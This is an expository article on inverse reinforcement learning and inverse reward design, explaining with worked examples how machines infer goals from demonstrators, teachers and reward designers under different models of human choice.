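# How machines that learn goals from people model the demonstrator, the teacher and the reward designer

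## How can a machine infer a goal from what a person does?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. It is a branch of machine learning closely related to work in economics and psychology. It arose because programmers normally have to express a machine's goal as a formula, and for many tasks nobody can write a good one. When driving, for example, people balance speed against safety, comfort and the rules of the road. Abbeel and Ng noted in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that it can be hard to state the exact trade-offs. A competent driver can still show the machine how to drive, and IRL infers the goal from the demonstration.

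Stuart Russell posed this problem in 1998, and two years later Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Econometricians had already worked for years on much the same problem, which they called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is at Google Maps, where researchers used a model with 360 million parameters to estimate travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

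A machine can infer a person's goals from their behaviour only if it also assumes something about how those goals produce actions. This assumption is the human model. The machine might assume that the person always picks the best option, usually does, or acts partly for the benefit of whoever is watching. The same action can point to different goals under different assumptions. Much of the literature calls the learning machine a "robot", even where it is only a program.

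### States, actions and rewards

Most work on IRL models the person's situation as a Markov decision process. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as which square of a map a walker is on. An *action* is something the walker can do in that state, and it leads to a next state, possibly with some randomness. A *policy* gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. A *reward function* gives each state or outcome a number for how good it is. Later rewards may count for less, in which case they are multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay.

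A reward function over thousands of states would be a very long table. Researchers therefore often assume, as Abbeel and Ng did, that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features of the state:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ is a feature the machine can measure, and each weight w represents how much the person cares about that feature. Inferring the reward function then means inferring the weights.

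Suppose a walker has to cross a park to the far gate by one of two equally long routes, one over a square of pavement and the other over a square of grass. Each square has two features, whether it is the gate and whether it is grass. The gate has weight 10. Grass has weight 0 if people may walk on it and −2 if they may not.

To choose well, the walker has to look further ahead than the next square. The *Q-value* of an action adds the reward it brings at once to the rewards that follow if the walker acts as well as possible from then on:

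Q(s, a) = expected value of [R(s′) + γ × (the highest Q-value available in s′)]

Here s′ is the state that the action leads to, and there is no further reward after the walk ends at the gate. The walk is short, so γ can be 1. Stepping onto the pavement then has a Q-value of 0 + 10 = 10, whether or not grass is forbidden. Stepping onto the grass has a Q-value of 10 if grass is allowed and −2 + 10 = 8 if it is forbidden. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value in every state. The walker should therefore keep to the pavement if grass is forbidden, and has two equally good routes if it is allowed.

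Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine is given the layout of the park and the walker's behaviour, and has to infer how much weight the walker's reward function puts on grass.

One walk over the pavement does not determine the weight on grass. The walk fits weights of −2 and −50 equally well, and it also fits 0, since a walker with two equally good routes may take either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, but the difference between a grass weight of 0 and −2 matters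 a good deal when a robot is about to cross the park itself.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Since the evidence seldom singles out one reward function, a robot can hold a degree of belief in each candidate. This was the proposal of Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in 2007. They illustrate the need for it with a four-state problem in which a high reward at any one of three different states would explain the same policy. Their method applies Bayes' rule to reward functions:

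P(R | behaviour) = P(behaviour | R) × P(R) / P(behaviour)

P(R) is the *prior*, the robot's belief in a reward function before it has observed the person. The prior can be flat or carry background knowledge. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that favours rewards near zero for problems in which most states hardly matter. P(behaviour | R) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a person with reward function R would have acted this way. The left side is the *posterior*, the belief after the observation. If the person's policy stays the same over time, the likelihood of a series of actions is the product of the likelihoods of the individual actions.

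The denominator, P(behaviour), is a sum over every candidate reward function and is usually too large to compute. Ramachandran and Amir use sampling to avoid computing it. Their algorithm takes a random walk through the space of reward functions, and each step requires only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, in which the denominator cancels. They tested it on simulated agents in random problems of 10 to 1,000 states. The agents were good but imperfect. One had stopped learning early, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm.

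In the framework of *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), changing the model of the demonstrator changes only the likelihood function. Without a model, the robot has no likelihood and cannot update its beliefs about the person's goal.

Watching people for longer does not remove the need for the assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the link between a person's reward function and behaviour a planner, and they showed that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner connects the two. To prove this, they chose a planner that outputs the observed behaviour whatever the reward. A less artificial planner reliably picks the worse of two options, so the walker on the pavement may be someone who loves grass and plans this way. That sounds absurd because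 of a belief we hold about people, which no record of the walker's movements could supply.

Demonstrations are only one kind of evidence about a person's goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats even a designer's written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment the designer had in mind. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the same Bayesian treatment to comparisons, physical corrections and switching a robot off.

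### Grass and pavement

The park example is adapted from Milli and Dragan's *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019). In their version, a robot watches a person walk to a goal and has to infer whether walking on grass is acceptable. It already knows that walking on pavement always is. Before the walk, it gives each possibility a probability of 1/2.

Suppose first that the person walks as if no one were learning from it. Milli and Dragan call such a person a *literal human*. If grass is allowed, the two routes are equally good and the person takes each with probability 1/2. If grass is forbidden, the person always takes the pavement. A robot that reasons with this human model is a *literal robot*. When it sees the person on the pavement, Bayes' rule gives

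P(allowed | pavement) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3

When the person takes the pavement, the machine's belief that grass is allowed drops from 1/2 to 1/3. The drop is modest because a person allowed on the grass would still take the pavement half the time. If the person had crossed the grass, the belief would have risen to 1, because under this model nobody walks on forbidden grass.

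The robot becomes more certain as it observes more walks. After two independent walks over the pavement, it believes with probability 1/5 that grass is allowed, and after three the probability is 1/9. The estimate also depends on the prior. A robot that began 90 percent sure that grass was allowed would still be about 82 percent sure after one walk.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give the general form of this arithmetic. Take two candidate goals, and an action that is optimal under both. If k actions are optimal under the first goal and m under the second, and the person chooses evenly among optimal actions, then the belief in the first goal after seeing the shared action is

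m × b₁ / (m × b₁ + k × b₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the prior beliefs in the two goals. For "grass is forbidden", k is 1 and m is 2, which gives 2/3. This is a ceiling. Crediting the person with ever greater skill at choosing the best action will not lift the belief above 2/3 on one observation, because the remaining doubt comes from the tie between the two routes.

The robot now has to act on a belief of 1/3. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it does best on average over its remaining uncertainty by acting as if the mean of its posterior were the true reward function, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards. In the park, the mean weight on grass is 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × (−2), or about −1.33, so the robot should cross a square of grass only when that saves more than 1.33 points elsewhere. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016)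 gives an example of how a robot should use a person's reward without adopting the person's desires. A robot that learns from someone's mornings that the person wants coffee should help the person get coffee, but has no reason to want any itself.

Now suppose the person knows the robot is watching and wants it to learn the rule. If grass is allowed, the literal robot would assign the truth a probability of only 1/3 after seeing a walk over the pavement, but 1 after seeing a walk over the grass. Since the routes are equally long, the person always takes the more informative one, over the grass. If grass is forbidden, the person takes the pavement as before. Milli and Dragan use the term *pedagogic human* for someone who chooses actions based on what they will teach the robot.

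A robot that expects this kind of teaching draws a much stronger conclusion from the same walk over the pavement:

P(allowed | pavement) = (0 × 1/2) / (0 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 0

If grass had been allowed, the person would have been on it. A favourable prior on grass being allowed doesn't change this inference, because any prior multiplied by a likelihood of zero is zero. A robot that reasons this way is a *pragmatic robot*, which Milli and Dragan also call a pedagogic robot. The word "pragmatic" comes from the study of language, where listeners consider what a speaker could have said but did not.

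| Robot | Assumed chance of pavement if grass is allowed | Assumed chance of pavement if grass is forbidden | Belief in "allowed" after pavement | Belief in "allowed" after grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal robot, assumes a literal human | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Pragmatic robot, assumes a pedagogic human | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two robots have the same prior, see the same walk and apply the same rule of inference. Their human models differ only in the probability that a person who is allowed to walk on the grass will take the pavement.

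The game theory term *best response* describes how the four roles fit together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as the policy that earns the most reward given a fixed policy for the other player. Suppose both players in the park score the logarithm of the probability that the robot ends up assigning to the truth. A robot with the right human model then does best on average by holding exactly the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives, so the literal robot's inference is a best response to the literal human. The pedagogic human's choice of route is a best response to the literal robot, and the pragmatic robot's inference is a best response to the pedagogic human. In a richer problem, the sequence could continue with a person who teaches the pragmatic robot and a robot that expects this. In the park it stops, because the pedagogic human and the pragmatic robot already communicate perfectly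 and neither can gain by changing.

All of this depends on the robot having the right model of the person. If a pragmatic robot observes a literal human and grass is allowed, there is a 1/2 chance that the person takes the pavement and the robot becomes certain, wrongly, that grass is forbidden. If a literal robot observes a pedagogic human, a walk over the pavement proves that grass is forbidden, but the robot still assigns a probability of 1/3 to its being allowed. Milli and Dragan describe the first inference as too strong and the second as too weak.

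The certainty also causes a problem if the literal human takes the pavement one day and the grass the next. The pragmatic robot's model gives that pair of walks probability 0 whether grass is allowed or forbidden, so applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. Ramachandran and Amir's own likelihood avoids this by giving every action some probability, with more for actions that have higher Q-values. This form of noisy choice is called Boltzmann choice.

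## What difference does it make to assume exact or noisy choice?

Suppose a person picks option A over option B. A machine that assumes people always choose the best option can conclude only that A is at least as good as B. If it assumes instead that people sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer when more is at stake, their choices are also evidence of how much better A is.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that most IRL algorithms assume one of three models of choice: exact optimality, Boltzmann choice or maximum causal entropy. Maximum causal entropy grew out of a version of Boltzmann choice in which the person picks a whole path at once.

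### From Luce's rule to Boltzmann choice

Exact optimality is the easiest to write down. If k options tie for the highest value, then

P(option) = 1/k for each of the k best options, and 0 for every other option

The even split between equally good actions is an extra assumption. In their 2024 analysis, Skalse and Abate leave it out and use only the set of actions the person takes in each state. They would not normally expect the split to carry any information about the reward.

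Boltzmann choice comes from the study of human decisions. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace it to the choice axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce. In Luce's rule every option has a positive desirability v, and people choose options in proportion to it:

P(o) = v(o) / (sum of v over all options)

The odds between two options therefore depend only on those two, whatever else is on offer. Boltzmann choice is the special case in which desirability grows exponentially with value:

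P(o) = exp(β × value of o) / (sum of exp(β × value) over all options)

When β is 1, one extra point of value multiplies an option's odds against any other by about 2.7. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the model approaches exact optimality.

Ramachandran and Amir applied this rule to single actions, with the Q-value as the value, so that P(a | s, R) is proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)). They described β as confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose good actions. They also assumed that the demonstrator is trying to collect reward rather than trying out actions to learn about them. Because the model relies on Q-values, it describes a person who may make a mistake now but rates every action as if they could make none later, which is a little odd.

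In the park, walking on forbidden grass loses the walker 2 points, so with β = 1 the walker takes the pavement with probability 0.88 when grass is forbidden. After one walk over the pavement, the literal robot's belief that grass is allowed falls from 0.5 to 0.36, close to the 1/3 it reached under exact optimality. The models differ more after a walk over the grass. Under exact optimality, the robot became certain that grass was allowed, but under Boltzmann choice its belief rises only to 0.81, because the walker might have broken the rule by mistake.

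### How noise reveals the strength of a preference

With only two options, the Boltzmann formula simplifies to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

This is the logistic function, and it is the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers from a language model and developers fit a reward function to their choices. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers usually fix β at one value for all annotators and comparisons.

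A machine starts with two hypotheses about a person, each with a probability of 0.5. Under hypothesis 1, the person values A over B by 1 point, and under hypothesis 2, by 3 points.

If the person chooses exactly, both hypotheses predict A every time, so observing A repeatedly can't distinguish between them. A single B rules out both.

If the person is a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1, the probability of A is 0.73 under hypothesis 1 and 0.95 under hypothesis 2. One choice of A then gives

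P(hypothesis 2 | A) = 0.95 / (0.73 + 0.95) ≈ 0.57

The probabilities of B are 0.27 and 0.05, so one choice of B gives

P(hypothesis 1 | B) = 0.269 / (0.269 + 0.047) ≈ 0.85

The mistake is much more informative than the correct choice, since both hypotheses lead the machine to expect an A. Over many choices, the machine can use the error rate to tell the hypotheses apart. After nine As and one B, hypothesis 2 is more likely, with a probability of 0.66, but after eight As and two Bs, hypothesis 1 is more likely, with a probability of 0.79.

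How much the machine learns depends heavily on β:

| β | Chance of A, hypothesis 1 | Chance of A, hypothesis 2 | Belief in hypothesis 2 after one A | Belief in hypothesis 1 after one B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | almost 1 | 0.50 | almost 1 |
| Exact optimality | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | undefined |

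The row for β = 10 is somewhat suspect. A single B there favours hypothesis 1 by about 485 million to one, but both hypotheses make a B extremely unlikely. If a real person chose B, it would be more sensible to suspect that they had misread the question or that β was wrong. The machine can infer from a person's mistakes how much they care only if those mistakes follow the assumed pattern.

### Choosing a whole path

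A driver may choose a route as a whole and not one junction at a time. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential rule to complete paths:

P(path) = exp(total reward along the path) / Z

Z is the sum of the same exponential over all paths. There is no separate β, because larger reward weights have the same effect.

Ziebart and colleagues derived this formula from feature counts, such as the miles of motorway and the number of left turns in a trip. Many probability distributions over paths would reproduce the average counts in the demonstrations. They chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, because it adds no preference between paths beyond what the counts require. That distribution has the exponential form above. To find the weights, their algorithm compares the observed counts with the model's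 predictions. If drivers make fewer left turns than predicted, it lowers the weight on left turns, and it repeats such adjustments until the counts match.

Models of noisy choice can predict different behavior depending on whether the person chooses between whole paths or one action at a time. For example, a driver may have three equally good paths to a destination. One road from the start leads to path 3, and the other leads to a fork where paths 1 and 2 separate. If the driver chooses between whole paths, each has probability 1/3. If the driver chooses one action at a time, the two roads at the start have equal Q-values and are equally likely, so path 3 has probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a defect of the action model, because equally good paths get different probabilities and the best policy may not be the most probable one.

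They tested the models on more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. After training on a fifth of the trips, each model predicted the routes of 7,403 others from the start and destination alone. One of the models was maximum margin planning, a method that looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated routes score clearly higher than all the alternatives.

| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
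|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice over actions | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Boltzmann choice over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Both noisy models predicted drivers' routes better than maximum margin planning, which has trouble when no reward function makes the observed behaviour optimal. The difference between the two noisy models was statistically significant but small. The test measured only these predictions. It could not check whether the inferred reward functions were right, because nobody knew the drivers' true ones.

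### When luck plays a part

In the taxi study, each turn led to a known road. Where chance affects the outcome, the path model wrongly treats a lucky outcome as something a person can choose. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that chance had only a limited effect on behaviour.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives an example in which this assumption fails. A traveller can take a safe road to a goal worth 1 point, or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a disaster worth −100 points the other half. The shortcut is worth −49.5 points on average, so hardly anyone should take it.

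The path model multiplies each path's exponential by the probability of the chance events along it. Without discounting, the safe path has a weight of exp(1) = 2.72, the lucky shortcut 0.5 × exp(1) = 1.36, and the unlucky shortcut practically 0. The model therefore predicts a successful shortcut one time in three and almost never a disaster. No real traveller could behave like this, because the shortcut ends in disaster half the time. If γ is below about 0.31, the safe road's later arrival is discounted so heavily that the model makes the shortcut the more likely choice.

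Maximum causal entropy, introduced in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010), fixes this. Causal entropy measures how spread out the person's actions are, given only what the person knows at each step. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which applies the same principle to very large populations, explains that "causal" means an action may depend on past states but not on future ones.

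The resulting model has three equations:

Q_soft(s, a) = expected value of [R(s′) + γ × V_soft(s′)]

V_soft(s) = (1/β) × log(sum of exp(β × Q_soft(s, a)) over all actions)

P(a | s) = exp(β × (Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)))

The second line is a softened maximum. If an ordinary maximum replaces it, the first line gives the usual Q-value and the person becomes an exact optimiser. Equivalently, the person in the softened version maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, with 1/β as the size of the bonus. In the shortcut example with β = 1, Q_soft is 1 for the safe road and −49.5 for the shortcut, so the chance of taking the shortcut is less than one in 10²¹.

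Gleave and Toyer prove that maximum causal entropy gives the same probabilities as the path model when each action has a certain outcome. In the three-path example with β = 1, the fork's soft value is log 2 higher than that of either path beyond it, so the driver heads for the fork with probability 2/3, and each path again has probability 1/3.

Maximum causal entropy can favour a worse action because it gives the fork extra value. If path 3 is better than the others by half a point, the driver still heads for the fork 55 percent of the time, because there are two paths beyond it. Boltzmann choice over actions never favours a worse action in this way. Skalse and Abate suggest that maximum causal entropy might nevertheless suit people, because someone with limited ability to plan may avoid a strategy that a single mistake would spoil, such as a slightly faster train journey with several connections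 to catch.

Ziebart and colleagues compared their 2010 maximum causal entropy model with maximum margin planning on a simulated helicopter. They produced five imperfect demonstrations of hovering by choosing actions noisily from an optimal controller. Maximum margin planning learned a poor controller because no reward function made the demonstrations optimal. The maximum causal entropy controller performed better than the demonstrations. Because the demonstrations were noisy by design, the experiment is better evidence that ignoring noise is harmful than of what human mistakes look like.

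According to Gleave and Toyer, maximum causal entropy was the most popular approach to IRL by 2022. Researchers had extended it to simulated robots with continuous movements, while Bayesian IRL had worked only on fairly small problems.

### What unlimited data can reveal

More data reduces some kinds of uncertainty about a reward function but not others. Skalse and Abate worked out what remains unknown even if the machine observes the person's complete policy and has the right model of choice. They call this uncertainty *partial identifiability*.

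Suppose three options are worth 10, 9 and 0 points to one person, and 10, 1 and 0 to another. If both choose exactly, they always pick the first option, so the machine cannot tell them apart or determine what to do if that option runs out. If both are Boltzmann choosers with β = 1, the first person picks the second option 27 percent of the time, while the other picks it about once in 8,100 choices.

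A machine observing an exact optimiser can at best learn which policies are optimal, and only if the person takes each optimal action at least some of the time. It cannot learn how the other policies rank, because some reward functions share the same optimal policies but rank the rest differently. The only exception is a world with one state and two actions. If the person is instead a Boltzmann chooser or a maximum causal entropy chooser, the machine can learn the ranking of all policies.

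Even then it does not learn the reward function exactly. Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the state the person leaves, the action and the state the person reaches. If the machine knows β, two kinds of change to the reward function have no effect on behaviour:

- *Potential shaping* gives every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. With γ = 1, for example, the new reward could pay a walker 5 points for stepping onto a certain square and charge 5 for leaving it. Over a whole walk, such payments cancel out, apart from an amount that depends only on where the walk began.
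- *S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible results of an action and keeps the average the same. A bet on a fair coin could pay 10 for heads and 0 for tails, or the other way round. It is worth 5 either way.

These changes are harmless while the robot uses the reward function in the world where it learned it, but they can matter a great deal in a different world. If the coin in a new world always lands heads, the first version of the bet gives 10 points and the second gives none. A robot choosing between the bet and a guaranteed 5 points could not determine which is better.

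Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny change in the world's probabilities can have this effect. Any policy the machine observes fits two reward functions that are as far apart in the new world as their measure of distance allows. In the coin example, suppose the reward for heads rises by a million points and the reward for tails falls by a million. With a fair coin, the value of the bet stays the same, but if the coin lands heads 50.1 percent of the time, the bet is worth 2,000 points more. Changing the discount factor causes the same problem with potential shaping. The machine could use a prior that makes such extreme rewards unlikely, but its conclusion would then rest on the prior and not on what the person did.

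If the machine does not know β, it also cannot tell from choices alone whether a person has strong preferences or chooses carefully. The choice probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the reward, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. A person with β = 3 who prefers A by 1 point chooses A 95 percent of the time, and so does a person with β = 1 who prefers it by 3. If the machine assumes β = 1, it will infer that both people prefer A by 3 points, when the first has a weaker preference and chooses more carefully.

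A machine that assumes the wrong β can still learn the ratios between one person's preferences, such as that someone dislikes grass twice as much as mud. It can also still rank policies correctly, so a wrong β alone does not lead a robot to the wrong policy once it has settled on a reward function, though other errors in the model can. The scale of the person's reward matters when the robot has to weigh it against something else, such as another person's reward. To separate the scale from β, the machine needs evidence about β from another source.

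### Copies of an option

Boltzmann probabilities also depend on how the machine divides up the options. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Both routes are equally good, so the model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the machine adds two more routes on the right, almost identical to the existing one, the probability of going left falls to 0.25, even though the person probably hasn't become that much more inclined to go right.

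Luce's rule leads directly to this result, because the odds between the left route and each right route have to stay even, however many right routes there are. Critics pointed out the problem long before anyone used the rule in robotics.

Copies of an option affect what the machine learns as well as what it predicts. In the earlier example with β = 1, one choice of A raised the belief in hypothesis 2 to 0.57. If the list contains ten copies of B, the same choice raises it to 0.76, because the person has passed over more alternatives. If the list contains two copies of A and one B, the belief rises only to 0.54. A model that assumes exact choice and splits ties evenly has a milder form of the same problem. If the park had a second grass route, a walker allowed on the grass would take the pavement only a third of the time. After seeing the walker take the pavement, the literal robot would then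 lower its belief that grass is allowed to 1/4 instead of 1/3.

Robots meet this problem constantly, since an arm can reach for a cup in endlessly many slightly different ways. Bobu and colleagues propose a model called LESS, which divides each path's weight by its similarity to all the available paths:

P(path) is proportional to exp(reward of the path) / (total similarity of the path to all paths)

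The model measures similarity by features, such as the distance from a table, so two paths with nearly the same features count almost as one. In the obstacle example, the left route keeps a weight of 1 and the three right routes get 1/3 each, so the probability of going left returns to 0.5.

The researchers tested this with 77 people online, who chose routes across a small grid. In the group with one good route on each side, 47.5 percent went left. The other group, of 37 people, had two extra routes on the right, and 41 percent went left. For this group, Boltzmann choice predicted 23 percent and LESS predicted 47.5 percent. The 41 percent differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction, although with so few people the test could have missed a moderate error in LESS. People also preferred one of the three right-hand routes over the other two, which neither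 model predicted.

This casts some doubt on the earlier argument against choosing one action at a time. In the three-path example, Ziebart and colleagues thought each path should have probability 1/3. That seems reasonable if paths 1 and 2 are different roads, but if they differ only in which lane the driver uses, the action model's probability of 1/2 for path 3 seems better. The reward function alone doesn't determine which case applies, so the machine also needs information about which options people regard as distinct.

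Bobu and colleagues then used simulated demonstrators to examine how LESS affects inference. The machine inferred the reward better when its model matched the way the demonstrator chose, whether that was LESS or Boltzmann. A machine that assumed Boltzmann choice learned too little from a path with many similar alternatives and too much from an unusual one.

They also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a mug, with instructions such as keeping it away from a laptop. A computer cannot list every path an arm might take, so the researchers compared each demonstration with a random sample of paths and repeated the inference with different samples. In the laptop task, with a single demonstration, LESS was more consistent than Boltzmann inference when the sample had 100 paths or fewer, and the two were about equally consistent with 300 or more. But when the researchers combined all 12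 demonstrations, Boltzmann inference was more consistent with small samples. They think a few unusual demonstrations dominated the Boltzmann results each time, which would make those results stable whether or not they were correct. The researchers could not tell which model was more accurate because they did not know the participants' true reward functions.

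## How does inverse reward design model the person who writes a reward?

In the models so far, a person walks, drives or picks an option while the machine observes. Engineers more often write a reward function, run the robot, and adjust the weights until it does what they want. The result is a *proxy reward*, which can differ from the *true reward*, the function that expresses what they actually want. Inverse reward design (IRD) is the problem of inferring the true reward from the proxy and the environment the designer wrote it for. Like IRL, IRD needs a human model, but its model describes how a person chooses between reward functions.

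### The reward design problem

IRD grew out of a question about evolution. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto asked which reward function would serve an animal best. They start with a learning agent, a set of reward functions it could have, a range of environments, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole life. The best reward function produces the highest average fitness, but it need not closely resemble the fitness function.

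Singh and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated creature on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by 1 for every time step on which the creature was not hungry. Drinking did not directly raise fitness, but the creature could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one penalized the creature 0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, and 0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst. But a creature rewarded too strongly for not being thirsty neglected to eat.

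In this account, the designer is competent and the agent is limited. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, likewise treat a well-chosen reward as a way to make up for an agent's limited computing power. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treated the designer as limited, with the proxy differing from the true reward because people make mistakes and leave things out.

"Inverse Reward Design" models a designer who has a true reward in mind and a set of possible proxies to choose from. The designer also has a *world model*, which is a Markov decision process without the rewards, and an *agent model*, which is a belief about how the robot will behave under each proxy. The reward design problem is to pick the proxy that leads the robot to earn the most true reward in that world. In the inverse problem, the machine is given the designer's chosen proxy and everything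 else except the true reward, which it has to infer.

The thirsty creature shows why the definition needs an agent model. A machine that took the creature's reward function at face value would conclude that water was valuable in itself. If the machine also modeled the creature as having to learn by trial and error, it could explain the penalty without drawing that conclusion.

### From a proxy to a likelihood

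Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour with high true reward in the training environment. To turn this into a likelihood, they model how the designer expects the robot to behave. They use the path model of Ziebart and colleagues with the proxy as the reward, so the designer expects the robot to favour paths that score well under the proxy but sometimes take worse ones.

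The next step is to score this behaviour by the true reward. Rewards are weighted sums of features, so the machine only needs the average features of the robot's paths, such as the average length and the average number of grass squares. Multiplying these by the true weights gives the true reward that the designer can expect from the proxy. The designer then makes a Boltzmann choice between proxies:

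P(proxy | true reward) = exp(β × expected true reward under the proxy) / Z(true reward)

Z is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. β measures the designer's skill, and a perfectly skilled designer always finds a proxy that works best in training. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over true rewards.

The proxy's weights affect the likelihood only through the behaviour they lead to, so two proxies with different weights are the same evidence if they make the robot take the same paths in training.

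In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell said that the model basically assumes the designer has kept adjusting the reward until the behaviour suits the training environment. He gave two readings of "training environment". It can be the world in which the designer tested the robot, which the machine can often look up. It can also be the situation the designer had in mind, which the machine has to estimate, as a good employee estimates what the boss was picturing when giving an instruction.

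In this model, a designer makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, and the mistakes are otherwise independent. The model therefore does not fit a designer who always underrates the same danger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors like this for later work.

### Two routes and three candidates

Suppose the training environment has two routes to a target. Route G has length 4 and crosses 2 squares of grass. Route D has length 6 and stays on dirt. The designer writes a proxy reward that makes the robot take D.

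The machine considers three candidates for the true weights on length, grass and lava, and gives each the same prior probability. To keep the arithmetic simple, the imagined robot always takes the best route under its proxy. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which presents a variant of IRD with a separate proxy for each training environment, makes the same assumption. Suppose also that the same number of available proxies lead to each route.

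| True weights (length, grass, lava) | True reward of G | True reward of D | Chance of a proxy that leads to D, β = 1 | Posterior, β = 1 | Posterior, exact designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2, 0) | −8 | −6 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| (−1, −2, −10) | −8 | −6 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 0, 0) | −4 | −6 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0 |

The third candidate describes someone who cares only about a short route. That person would have wanted G and could easily have written a proxy for it, so belief in this candidate falls from 1/3 to 0.06. It would fall to 0 only if the designer were exact, because a noisy designer might have written the wrong proxy by accident.

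The first two candidates remain equally likely. They differ only in the weight on lava, and no training route touches lava, so each proxy earns the same true reward under both. Changing β or adding more proxies for the same two routes won't separate them. The machine therefore keeps whatever it believed beforehand about the weight on lava relative to the other weights.

This holds even if the designer wrote a lava weight of −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that consequence and say that rewards that produce similar behaviour in training should be equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote. This is the right rule for a weight that nobody thought about, but it discards information when the designer set the weight with care.

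The belief in the third candidate depends on the assumption that equal numbers of proxies lead to D and to G. A proxy leads to D whenever it penalizes a square of grass more than a step, so if both weights range over the same values, half of the proxies lead to each route, ignoring ties. The belief would be 0.13 if three times as many proxies led to D as to G, and 0.03 if three times as many led to G as to D. This is the problem of copied options with reward functions as the copies, and nobody has a list of the reward functions a designer seriously considered.

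*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives a more everyday example. Alice is setting up an assistant that buys flights. She would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. Her first proxy counts only the price, and the assistant picks a 6-dollar flight with a stop. After she adds a penalty of 5 for stops, it picks the 7-dollar nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten to penalize overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly picked one. IRD can learn from her proxy only that the nonstop flight was the best one on offer.

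It would not help much if Alice were more skilled. As Mindermann and colleagues point out, a perfectly rational designer reveals only which proxy is best, so with four proxies there are four possible answers. If the machine instead asked her to compare the proxies two at a time, it could learn which of the 24 possible rankings is hers. The researchers therefore propose asking the designer to choose from small sets of proxies, including sets in which every choice leads to a flight she does not much like.

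### Noise in the designer and noise in the robot

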